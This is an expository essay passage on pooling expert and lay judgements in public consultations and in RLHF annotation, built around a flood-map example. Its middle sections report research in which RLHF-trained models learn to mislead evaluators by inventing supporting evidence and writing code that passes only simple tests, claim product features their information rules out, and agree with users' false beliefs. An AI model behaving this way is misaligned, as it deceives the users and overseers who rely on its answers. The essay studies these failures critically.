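All of these methods can protect expert knowledge if enough people recognise it when they see it. A comment might explain that a doorstep on Mill Lane is 40 centimetres below the flood level printed on the town's own map. Residents can compare two heights without being hydrologists, and both supporters and opponents of the wall could find the comment convincing. The same people might reject the faked-map claim because it offers no evidence. Bridging could then distinguish between the two comments, which a coverage audit would treat alike.

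However, many people would have to see the comment. Suppose the 5,000 residents submit 1,000 statements and each votes on 30. The average statement gets 150 votes, so even if every vote were an approval, it would fall far short of the 500 needed under justified representation. The town could predict the missing votes, as Remesh does, but a resident's opinions on parking and the riverside path reveal little about whether she would accept a survey of Mill Lane.

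A more technical comment might fail even with enough voters. If the hydrologists wrote only that the flood model underestimates friction in the river channel, most residents would have no way to judge the claim. In Polis, they would probably pass. On a system like Community Notes, they might not rate it, and a note effectively needs about ten ratings before X can show it.

Political disagreement can block even a comment that everyone understands. Suppose the hydrologists' comment starts with the ratings in the right-hand column of the table above, where 80% of each side find it helpful and it scores 0.45. Opponents of the wall then begin using the error to argue against the whole project. All 80 opponents rate the comment helpful, but only 8 of the 20 supporters still do. Total approval rises from 80% to 88%, but the score falls to 0.35 and the comment is no longer shown, although the evidence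 about Mill Lane hasn't changed.

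## Pooling annotators' preferences in AI training

A resident of Mill Lane might skip the consultation documents and ask an AI assistant whether her house could flood. The answer would depend partly on annotators' judgements of the model's outputs during training. A hydrologist can read a summary or a group statement and object to it, but she never sees these judgements, which change the model itself and therefore its answers to everyone.

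### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts with an LLM that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the two stages that follow. In the first, the LLM writes two answers to the same question and an annotator picks the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal answer. The developer uses many such choices to fit the reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. In the second stage, the developer trains the LLM to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the LLM could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

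The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The odds that she prefers A are therefore e^(r(A) − r(B)), and the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of those odds. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every score would leave them all unchanged.

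This formula does not include the annotator's identity. If two people choose differently, the model treats their disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion, even if one of them knows something the other doesn't.

### How training amplifies a majority error

Suppose annotators compare two answers about Mill Lane. One says, in fluent and reassuring prose, that the official map shows the lane as dry. The other says that the map is wrong and the lane would flood. Ninety per cent of the annotators prefer the first answer, and the other 10%, all hydrologists, prefer the second. The fitted scores then differ by

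r(wrong) − r(right) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

in favour of the error. Hiring more annotators from the same population would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

The second stage turns the gap into behaviour. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The odds of the wrong answer become

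new odds = original odds × 9^(1/λ)

| Penalty weight λ | Odds of the error, from even odds | Chance of the error, from 50% | Chance of the error, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 3% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 6,561 to 1 | 99.98% | 98.5% |

A model that starts out equally likely to give either of two answers matches the annotators' split when the penalty weight λ is 1. With a smaller λ, the model becomes more one-sided than the annotators. When λ is 0.5, an answer that one annotator in ten preferred appears once in every 82 replies.

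The last column shows that the original model's knowledge gives some protection. An LLM that had read the hydrologists' report might give the wrong answer only 1% of the time before RLHF. After RLHF with a strong penalty, it would still nearly always be right, but at λ = 0.5 it would give the wrong answer almost half the time.

Real training only approximates this formula. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the LLM directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. This method makes the same assumptions about choices and uses the same penalty, so in theory it amplifies the error just as much.

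### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two answers, the result can depart from what the majority wants. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of *hidden context*, information that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. An annotator's identity is one example, and her expertise is another, because the training data contain the question and the two answers but not the fact that a hydrologist chose between them.

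They proved that standard preference learning then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the probability that an answer beats another, averaged over all the other answers. Borda count is an old voting rule, and An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can use it without meaning to choose a voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

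Borda count ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the rest better off by 20 units each. The average benefit is 3.2 units per user, but the information loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Comparisons, like the rankings in the Habermas Machine, don't record how strong people's preferences are, so no method can always recover the average value from them alone. A warning about Mill Lane could lose in the same way, since it matters enormously to the few people who live there and clutters the answer for everyone else.

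### When most people's first choice loses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour.

| | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total |
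|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Three people out of five rank blue first, so blue would beat either rival head to head, but red wins when all three colors are options. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. The researchers confirmed this by training a small LLM, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. The model chose red almost every time, but it chose blue when they removed green.

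RLHF therefore doesn't always follow the majority, and this can help experts. In one example, five people rank three answers about Mill Lane: the correct one, a fluent but wrong one, and "I don't know". Two hydrologists rank the correct answer first and the wrong one last because it could get someone hurt. Three residents rank the wrong answer first, the correct one second and "I don't know" last. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the correct answer wins by seven points to six, although most of the group prefers the wrong one. In other cases the same rule hurts experts, because a correct answer that three of the five rank first can lose to a wrong one that everyone ranks first or second.

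Small minorities need far more luck. Suppose a share q of annotators rank the correct answer first and the error last, while everyone else ranks the error first and the correct answer second. If there are k other answers, the correct one wins when

q × (k + 2) > 1

If experts make up 40% of the annotators, one other answer is enough to preserve their knowledge. If they make up 10%, it takes nine, and with the hydrologists' 0.6%, it takes 165. Whether expert knowledge is preserved can therefore depend on how many bad answers the LLM happened to write for comparison, which is a poor safeguard.

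### What the proposed changes would do for experts

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single pooled reward, but most of them protect people whose tastes differ from the majority's rather than people who know more than the majority. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether annotators' judgements should serve as evidence about facts at all.

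#### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues want training to follow majority preferences more reliably. For each pair of answers, they count how many more people prefer one than the other. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities for the answers that no other set would beat, on average, in these comparisons. If one answer beats every other, it gets a probability of one. In their experiments, this method made the LLM choose blue whether or not green was an option. When the majorities formed a cycle, the LLM gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas ordinary RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

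That seems better for questions of taste, but it would hurt the hydrologists. In the example with "I don't know", they won by luck under Borda count. They would now lose, because the error beats the correct answer three to two, and the LLM would give only the error.

#### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of scores. In one version of their method, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

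P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. A large σ suggests that people judge an answer very differently.

The researchers tested the method on a mixture of two datasets, one in which annotators had picked the more helpful response and one in which they had picked the less harmful. The training data didn't show which dataset each comparison came from. The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. The rate was 25.1% for a standard reward model. When the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, the rate was 20.3% for the bell-curve version and 13.4% for a version with a more flexible range. Accuracy at picking the more helpful response to ordinary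 prompts fell only from 68.2% to about 66%.

For the town, the range may be most useful as a warning. A developer who saw a wide range would know that annotators disagree about the Mill Lane answer and could ask an engineer to look at it. Scoring by the bottom of the range is riskier. It penalises any answer that a small group strongly dislikes, which could eliminate the fluent error if the hydrologists rate it very low. But the people who think the town faked its map might rate the hydrologists' answer just as low, because it describes an honest mistake. A group as small as 0.6% of annotators could also fall below the 1% cutoff and have no effect.

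#### Rewards for separate groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group of annotators. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance. An algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refits each model to its new members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The developer then trains the AI to raise the score of whichever group is worst off, much as some of the mediators' rules protect the least satisfied member.

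The researchers first showed that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. They had GPT-4 play annotators with two different tastes. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 48.8%, slightly worse than chance, when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large. Judged by the minority's taste, an LLM trained on the ten-to-one data beat the starting model only 45% of the time. The worst-off-group method won 60% of the time by that taste and still did well by the majority's.

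This kind of fairness gives strange results when the question is factual. Suppose the algorithm identifies the hydrologists as a group. They give the correct answer a reward of 1 and the error 0, while the residents do the opposite. If the penalty is small enough to ignore, the worse-off group's reward is highest when the LLM gives each answer half the time. That is much better than 81 to 1 in favour of the error, but half the replies are still wrong. If believers in a faked map formed a third group with their own favourite answer, each answer would get a third of the replies.

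The algorithm might not identify the hydrologists as a separate group, because it groups annotators by all their choices, and the hydrologists' choices may differ from other annotators' only on flood maps.

Another approach, multi-objective RLHF, adds up separate rewards using weights the developer chooses. *MPO* (2025) describes it alongside MaxMin-RLHF and notes that both have practical limitations. Multi-objective RLHF can help experts because a group's weight need not depend on its size. Suppose the residents' reward model scores the error two points above the correct answer, and the hydrologists' model scores the correct answer four points above the error. The correct answer then wins if the hydrologists get more than a third of the weight, even if they are only 1% of the annotators. But the developer needs a model of who is skilled at what to set that weight sensibly.

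### Several acceptable answers

When a question has more than one good answer, picking a single winner can hide that. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the date of Malaysia's independence as an example in *Hidden Consensus*. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia formed in 1963, so people can reasonably accept either year.

The researchers wrote prompts from topics in Malaysian online discussions, with help from an LLM, and collected three AI responses to each. Twenty Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not and gave their reasons. Three participants judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts, and they could accept any number of responses. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Under a rule that keeps only the most accepted response, the response in the third position would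 win on only 14 prompts, although a majority accepted it on 73.

The 79% mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 65% of all the responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Their written reasons suggest, however, that they did not accept responses blindly.

Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, and a real one would give the runner-up a lower score rather than delete it. The effect would depend on the penalty, λ. If annotators prefer one response by 52% to 48%, an LLM that starts from even odds would end up favouring it by 1.2 to 1 at λ = 0.5 and 2.2 to 1 at λ = 0.1.

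The study is about answers that are acceptable from different points of view, not answers that only experts can recognise. Its rating format could still help experts. A resident who would choose the fluent answer about Mill Lane in a forced comparison might also mark the hydrologists' answer as acceptable. The ratings would then show support for both answers, but not which one was true.

### Rewards for persuasive errors

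So far, the two answers about Mill Lane have stayed the same while their probabilities changed. In practice, an LLM keeps writing new answers during training, and the ones that win approval become more common. If annotators can't tell good answers from merely convincing ones, training can make the LLM's errors more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people. In one task, an LLM answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge whether the answer was correct. Readers without a time limit had already established the right answers. In another task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to people's general preferences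 among chatbot responses.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs were barely more correct after RLHF, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the reading task, the trained LLM selected or invented supporting evidence. In the programming task, it was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people usually made, and it wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The evaluators lacked time rather than expertise, but an annotator who can't survey a river would have similar trouble checking claims about it.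 The LLMs were small, and the best models of late 2026 may make fewer such errors, or ones that are harder to spot.

Later work suggests that an LLM can keep the right information but stop reporting it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where an LLM helped customers choose products. Customers asked whether a product had a feature, and the LLM's information either confirmed the feature, ruled it out, or didn't mention it. The researchers compared the LLM before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the information ruled the feature out, the LLM claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the information didn't mention the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

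To see whether the LLM had become confused, the researchers also gave it multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to each option. Those probabilities changed less than its claims to customers did. An assistant could therefore have learned about the error in the flood map and still tell a resident of Mill Lane that she was safe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that evaluators who are sometimes mistaken may unintentionally reward dishonesty.

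#### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A resident might also tell the assistant that she thinks her street is safe when it isn't. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) examined whether reward models favour responses that agree with such mistakes. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and, for each prompt, had an LLM write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

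They then had an LLM write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made agreement with the error more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the others. The second result shows that stronger training isn't harmful in itself, because it amplifies whatever the reward model favours, including accuracy.

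Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might reward agreement. A supportive response can feel kinder, even to an annotator who knows it is wrong. The annotator may also share the user's misconception, which is the problem the hydrologists face.

Their theory also offers experts some hope. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds across comparisons, not on how many comparisons agreement wins. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing response by 55% to 45% in nine comparisons, but the correction by 95% to 5% in a tenth. The log-odds total 1.8 for agreement and 2.9 for correction, so correction gets the higher average reward. A response that lets people check the error for themselves, as the doorstep comparison does, could therefore make up for many narrow losses.

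The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief, and they work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. This would help less, because developers must already know which beliefs are false. A developer who relied on the official map would penalise the correct answer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives another reason not to expect people to approve of an answer just because it is true. In its experiment, AI assistants persuaded people of false answers, and the researchers found no evidence that the assistants were more persuasive when arguing for true ones.

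#### Replacing the annotators

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using automatic checks, which work well for programs and mathematical proofs. No such check exists for Mill Lane unless somebody surveys it. Developers can also use AI judges. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human annotations can improve them further.

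However, a model can outperform the average rater without reflecting expert knowledge. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analysed a dataset in which both ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts had compared AI responses. Three LLM judges agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'. The experts didn't provide a simple standard, though, because the two who judged each item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

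## Keeping annotators' expertise in AI training

Standard RLHF gives a hydrologist's careful choice and a hurried guess the same weight. The simplest correction adds one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. Annotator i then prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(i prefers a to b) = σ(β_i × (r(a) − r(b)))

Here r is the reward, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. β_i is the annotator's reliability. When β_i is 0, she picks at random, and as it grows, she picks the higher-reward answer more consistently. If every β_i is 1, the formula is the standard one.

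### One expert against six

Suppose one expert picks the correct answer about Mill Lane and six other annotators pick the fluent but wrong one. The developer knows that one answer's reward is a point higher than the other's, but not which answer is better. With that gap, an annotator is e^β times as likely to pick the better answer as the worse one, so β is the log-odds weight from jury theory. As in the earlier group of seven, the expert is right 95% of the time and the others 60%.

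| How the developer sets β | Expert's β | Each other annotator's β | Chance that the expert's answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2.94 | 0.41 | 63% |
| Assumed equal | 1 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Inferred from agreement, when the six share a misconception | 0 | 2.94 | 1 in 47 million |

With the true values, the expert narrowly wins, as before. With equal values, the developer is almost sure that she is wrong.

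Inferring β from agreement can rate the expert correctly or incorrectly, depending on whether the six make independent errors. If they do, then over many questions she will match the majority about 80% of the time and each of the others will match it about 67% of the time, so an algorithm that uses agreement will correctly rate her highest. If the six have all relied on the same map, she will look like a guesser, as the experts did in the earlier example of 20 streets. The last row uses the accuracies from that example, 50% for her and 95% for the others.

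### The Expertise Problem

Giving each person a single β still treats a hydrologist as equally good at judging poetry and flood maps. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), an early statement of this problem, makes β depend on both the annotator and the two items she is comparing. The training algorithm isn't given β, so it has to learn which annotators to query about which comparisons.

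They extended an existing RLHF benchmark in which simulated teachers compare clips of simulated machines. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Each of the four teachers had a speciality, a region of the task where her β was highest, and became less reliable further from it. Some comparisons fell between specialities, so no teacher judged them well. The town's equivalent might be a choice between an answer about flooding and one about insurance.

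The researchers trained PEBBLE, a leading algorithm at the time, in four ways. The table shows average final scores out of 1,000 and standard deviations over five runs.

| Teacher | Comparisons chosen | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Those on which several reward models disagreed | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable for the comparison | Those on which several reward models disagreed | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
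| Most reliable for the comparison | Pairs of similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable for the comparison | A mix of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the right teacher more than tripled the walking score. The pole-balancing result is less certain because the scores varied widely between runs. Choosing similar clips makes it more likely that both fall within one teacher's speciality. But comparing similar clips can also be uninformative, which may be why choosing them lowered the pole-balancing score.

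The algorithm found the best teacher by looking up the true value of β, which nobody could do with real people. The experiment therefore measures how large the loss from random assignment can be, but not how much of it a developer could recover.

### Choosing whom to ask

Always asking the most reliable person isn't necessarily best, even when everyone's reliability is known. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a perfect judge always picks the better option, so her answers don't show how much better it is. Someone with a reliability parameter β of 1 picks the better option 52% of the time when the gap in reward is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so how often they make mistakes indicates the size of the gap.

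Their algorithm asks the teacher whose answer should most reduce its expected error. In a test with 21 simulated teachers who compared restaurants, it started with reliable teachers to learn which restaurants were better, then moved to less reliable ones to learn how much better. It beat a rule of always asking the most reliable teacher. But the method works only if people make mistakes because the options are close. Residents choose the wrong answer about Mill Lane because of the map, so their votes don't indicate how much better the right answer is.

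*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds prices for asking teachers. At each step, its algorithm either acts on what it has learned or pays to ask a teacher it chooses. In one simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests, and the algorithm had to find the better of two vaccines while keeping infections low.

| Test | Price | β |
|---|---|---|
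| Symptom survey | $1.20 | 0.36 |
| Antigen test | $42 | 1.32 |
| PCR test | $62 | 2.54 |

The algorithm identified the best vaccine with few tests. Methods that tested on a fixed schedule also found it, but they spent much more on testing. Vaccinating people at random and never testing earned slightly more reward on average because it had no testing costs, but it did not identify the best vaccine.

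These figures also show when many cheap judgements can replace a few expensive ones. If two options are close in value, the information one answer gives about the gap between them is proportional to β². About 50 surveys, costing $60 in total, would therefore match one $62 PCR test, so the cheapest and most expensive tests are almost equally good value. Matching the PCR test with antigen tests would cost about $155. The calculation assumes independent errors, so it would not apply to fifty residents who had all read the same map.

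More recent methods choose the question and the annotator together. Liu and colleagues describe one from 2026 that also lets reliability vary between types of question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that learns reliability in context at the same time as the reward. Freedman and colleagues tested their algorithm only on problems small enough for it to track every possible set of rewards, far below the scale of LLM training. They also warn that reliability estimates could follow seniority, education or cultural background, leading developers to stop asking some groups.

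### What choices alone cannot reveal

The formula depends only on the product of reliability (β) and the reward gap. An annotator with a β of 2 facing a gap of 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and so does one with a β of 1 facing a gap of 2. Freedman and colleagues show that developers can still find the ratio between two people's reliabilities by having both judge the same pair of answers. If one picks the better answer 95% of the time and the other 60%, the first is about 7.3 times as reliable, whatever the scale.

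The sign is a bigger problem for experts. If every reward gap and every β switches sign, the formula predicts the same choices. Developers therefore can't tell from the annotators' choices alone whether the hydrologists are right and the residents are systematically wrong, or the reverse. They usually avoid the ambiguity by requiring β to be zero or more, but that rules out a shared misconception and so settles the matter in favour of the majority.

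A single number per person can also hide an expert. Suppose one in 20 of the hydrologist's questions is about flooding, and she is right 95% of the time on those and 60% on the rest. Her overall accuracy is 62%, about the same as everyone else's. Her vote on Mill Lane would then have a weight of 0.48 instead of 2.94, and the six annotators in the first example would easily outvote her. *PEBS* (2026) reports that annotators also use a 0–100 rating scale in different ways, so a pooled reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

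#### Evidence from outside the crowd

Reliability is easier to estimate when the learner has some evidence of its own. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, trained a program to play a small version of Pac-Man with feedback from eight simulated trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%. Because the program also received the points its moves earned, its estimates of each trainer's accuracy converged on the true values, even for trainers who were usually wrong. Once it had learned that a trainer was wrong 80% of the time, her feedback was as useful as that of someone who was right 80% of the time. An LLM that answers questions about Mill Lane has no similar evidence of whether the lane floods.

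It may, however, have relevant knowledge from its earlier training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train an LLM and estimate annotators' reliability at the same time, without any verified answers. Their method treats each label as a mixture of the LLM's own prediction and a random guess. (Its reliability figure is the share of the first ingredient, from 0 to 1, and not the β above.)

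In one simulation, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time. They labelled physical common-sense questions with two options each, so the two bad annotators usually chose the same wrong answer. After ordinary training on these labels, the largest LLM answered 26% of test questions correctly. After training with REALM, it answered 76% correctly, close to the 78% it reached when trained on the true answers.

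This is encouraging because one correct annotator prevailed over a majority who shared an error. The LLM probably already had enough knowledge of the physical world to identify whose labels made sense. Consistent with this explanation, a medium-sized LLM got only 41% right when the researchers made the reliability estimates adjust slowly, because it learned from the bad labels before it could discount them. An LLM trained on the hydrologists' report might likewise learn to rate them as reliable, but one trained only on the official map would probably learn to favour the people who repeat it.

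The method also did well with real annotators. The researchers built a pool from the most and least accurate workers who had labeled Wikipedia comments for personal attacks. REALM reached 93.5% accuracy with the medium-sized LLM, compared with 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% for majority vote. REALM made almost no difference on a dataset whose annotators were all about equally good.

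### Filters that remove dissent

Some developers handle disagreement by filtering it out. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) infer each annotator's reliability from agreement among annotators, use it to estimate the true preference in each comparison, and discard the ties. In a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by ordinary annotators and domain experts, the share of ties was 12% under a simple vote and 29% under their method. In a second dataset, it was 12% and 32%.

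The remaining comparisons count for less when reliable annotators disagree. If five equally reliable people split four to one, the comparison gets a weight of about 0.64, versus 0.88 if they all agree (with the method's scaling constant set to 1). A lone hydrologist's dissent would therefore weaken the lesson that the map is right, but the LLM would still learn it. If her dissent helped produce a tie, the LLM would learn nothing from the comparison, which is better than learning the error but still loses her knowledge.

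LLMs trained on the filtered data generally scored higher on two tests of overall answer quality. For example, one model's win rate on difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Those tests don't show whether filtering removes correct dissent. Since the first dataset identifies its annotators, researchers could check in how many of the discarded comparisons the experts disagreed with everyone else.

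A filter can reverse an expert's label, which is worse than discarding it. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the RIME method that compares each label with the current reward models' predictions. It excludes labels that look untrustworthy and temporarily reverses any label to which the models give a probability below about 0.1%. If the models had already learned from thousands of residents that the map is right, the filter could count a hydrologist's objection as support for the map.

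Yuan and colleagues argue that such filters treat all disagreement as noise, when some of it comes from people applying different standards. Their alternative has four specialised reward models and a component that weights each one according to the input. It had the highest average score in all three groups of robot and navigation tasks they tried, although not on every task. However, the models specialise based on patterns in the labels, so a few hydrologists among thousands of annotators might never get a model of their own.

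Filtering can also start with recruitment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* contrasts two influential projects from 2022. OpenAI's InstructGPT screened annotators partly by agreement, whereas Anthropic chose its annotators mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. Anthropic's approach is less likely to exclude someone for knowing more than her colleagues.

### Specialists and written criteria

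A developer can avoid much of this estimation by sending flood questions only to hydrologists. Some division of labour like this is already common. Daniels-Koch and Freedman mention a summarisation project that trained some annotators to judge summaries of Reddit posts and others summaries of news articles. If three hydrologists who are each right 95% of the time judged every flood question independently, their majority would be right 99% of the time, and the other annotators' mistakes about the map would not enter the data.

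Questions that need a flood specialist can be hard to recognise. An automatic sorter might send "Is Mill Lane a good place to buy a house?" to an estate agent because it looks like a question about property. The developer also needs a way to decide who counts as a specialist, such as credentials or a short test.

In another approach, experts write down what a good answer must contain. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, uses 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion carries positive or negative points. An LLM checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total of their points divided by the maximum possible. Developers can also use this kind of score as a reward in training.

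Criteria for the question about Mill Lane might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Fluent wrong answer | Hydrologists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the lane could flood although the map shows it as dry | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to compare a doorstep with the flood level | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Reassures the resident on the basis of the map alone | −6 | Met | Not met |
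| Score | | −6/12 = −0.5 | 12/12 = 1 |

One hydrologist's knowledge now determines the reward, no matter how many annotators would have preferred the other answer. Checking whether an answer contains the warning is much easier than judging whether the warning is true, so the grader doesn't need to understand rivers.

Experts often disagree, though. Freedman and colleagues note that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known RLHF projects, and the pairs of experts in *Whose Gold?* disagreed even more often. OpenAI compared HealthBench's automatic grader with physicians who judged the same answers against the same criteria. The grader scored higher than the average physician on agreement with other physicians in five of seven areas. This shows that the grader can stand in for a typical physician, but not that either of them is right.

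HealthBench also has a smaller set of criteria that several physicians endorsed. Requiring agreement protects against one expert's eccentric opinion, but it could remove a point that only one expert knows. Written criteria also leave no dissenting votes in the data, so if a criterion's author had relied on the official map, the data would show no sign of a problem.

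## When expertise should count for more than numbers

How much weight experts should get depends on the question. Doctors who write the criteria for good medical answers have far more influence over an AI model than patients do. Few people would object to that, because the criteria concern what is medically correct, but many would if the same doctors also decided how much a country should spend on hospitals.

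### Three roles for a judgement

Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers can overrule an annotator they think is wrong. Under *evidence*, an annotator's judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something, so it would be irrational for them to ignore it just because they disagree. Under *authority*, annotators settle a question because they represent the public, as a small legislature would, and they don't have to show that their answer is correct.

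Evidence can concern either a fact or what the public thinks, and these call for different people.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement suggests | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misread the designers | One verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is wrong about the fact | Usually one verdict |
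| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Opinions differ | Report the share holding each view |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Opinions differ | A fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

Annotators will agree on a question of fact if they have all read the same wrong map. Their agreement is therefore not a reliable sign that they have converged on a real standard, though Coyne treats it as one.

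Coyne also warns against mixing roles that conflict. OpenAI's InstructGPT project marked down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That suits the extension role, and OpenAI said openly that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. The same filter would undermine any claim that annotators spoke for the public. A company that made this claim anyway would keep control while appearing to hand over responsibility.

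In the flood plan, evidence should settle whether the map is wrong, and whoever has the authority should decide how much to spend on the wall. The question "Is the plan acceptable?" mixes the two. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 commenters say yes, but 1,000 of those would say no if they knew that Mill Lane would flood. The town would report 60% approval for a plan that only 40% would accept if they knew this. It could instead ask people whether they would accept the plan if the map is right, and whether they would accept it if the map is wrong. A land survey of the lane would then show which answer to use. This would avoid having residents vote on hydrology, without giving the hydrologists extra votes. However, people may answer a hypothetical question carelessly.

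Coyne similarly recommends splitting annotation into separate tasks, each with its own recruits and rules. People with relevant knowledge would judge accuracy about medication doses. A representative group would decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but refusing to say raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This second recommendation is risky for a minority. If a representative group could decide whether an AI assistant mentions the dispute over the flood map, a majority with nothing at stake might prefer silence, and the people on Mill Lane would lose their warning.

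### The case for extra votes

Rule by the knowledgeable is called *epistocracy*. John Stuart Mill proposed its most moderate form, in which everyone has at least one vote and educated people have more. The philosopher David Estlund rejects this scheme but takes it seriously in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003). Aristotle had objected to rule by a wise few, arguing that even the wisest person usually decides better with help. Mill's scheme meets this objection by keeping everyone involved while still giving more weight to those who know more.

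On a question of fact, the mathematics supports unequal weights, as the earlier example of one expert and six weaker judges showed. But giving experts extra votes is a clumsy way to apply those weights. For thirty hydrologists to outvote 4,970 residents, each would need 166 votes. If those votes also counted on other matters, such as whether to keep the riverside path, the hydrologists would hold just over half the voting power there too.

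### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

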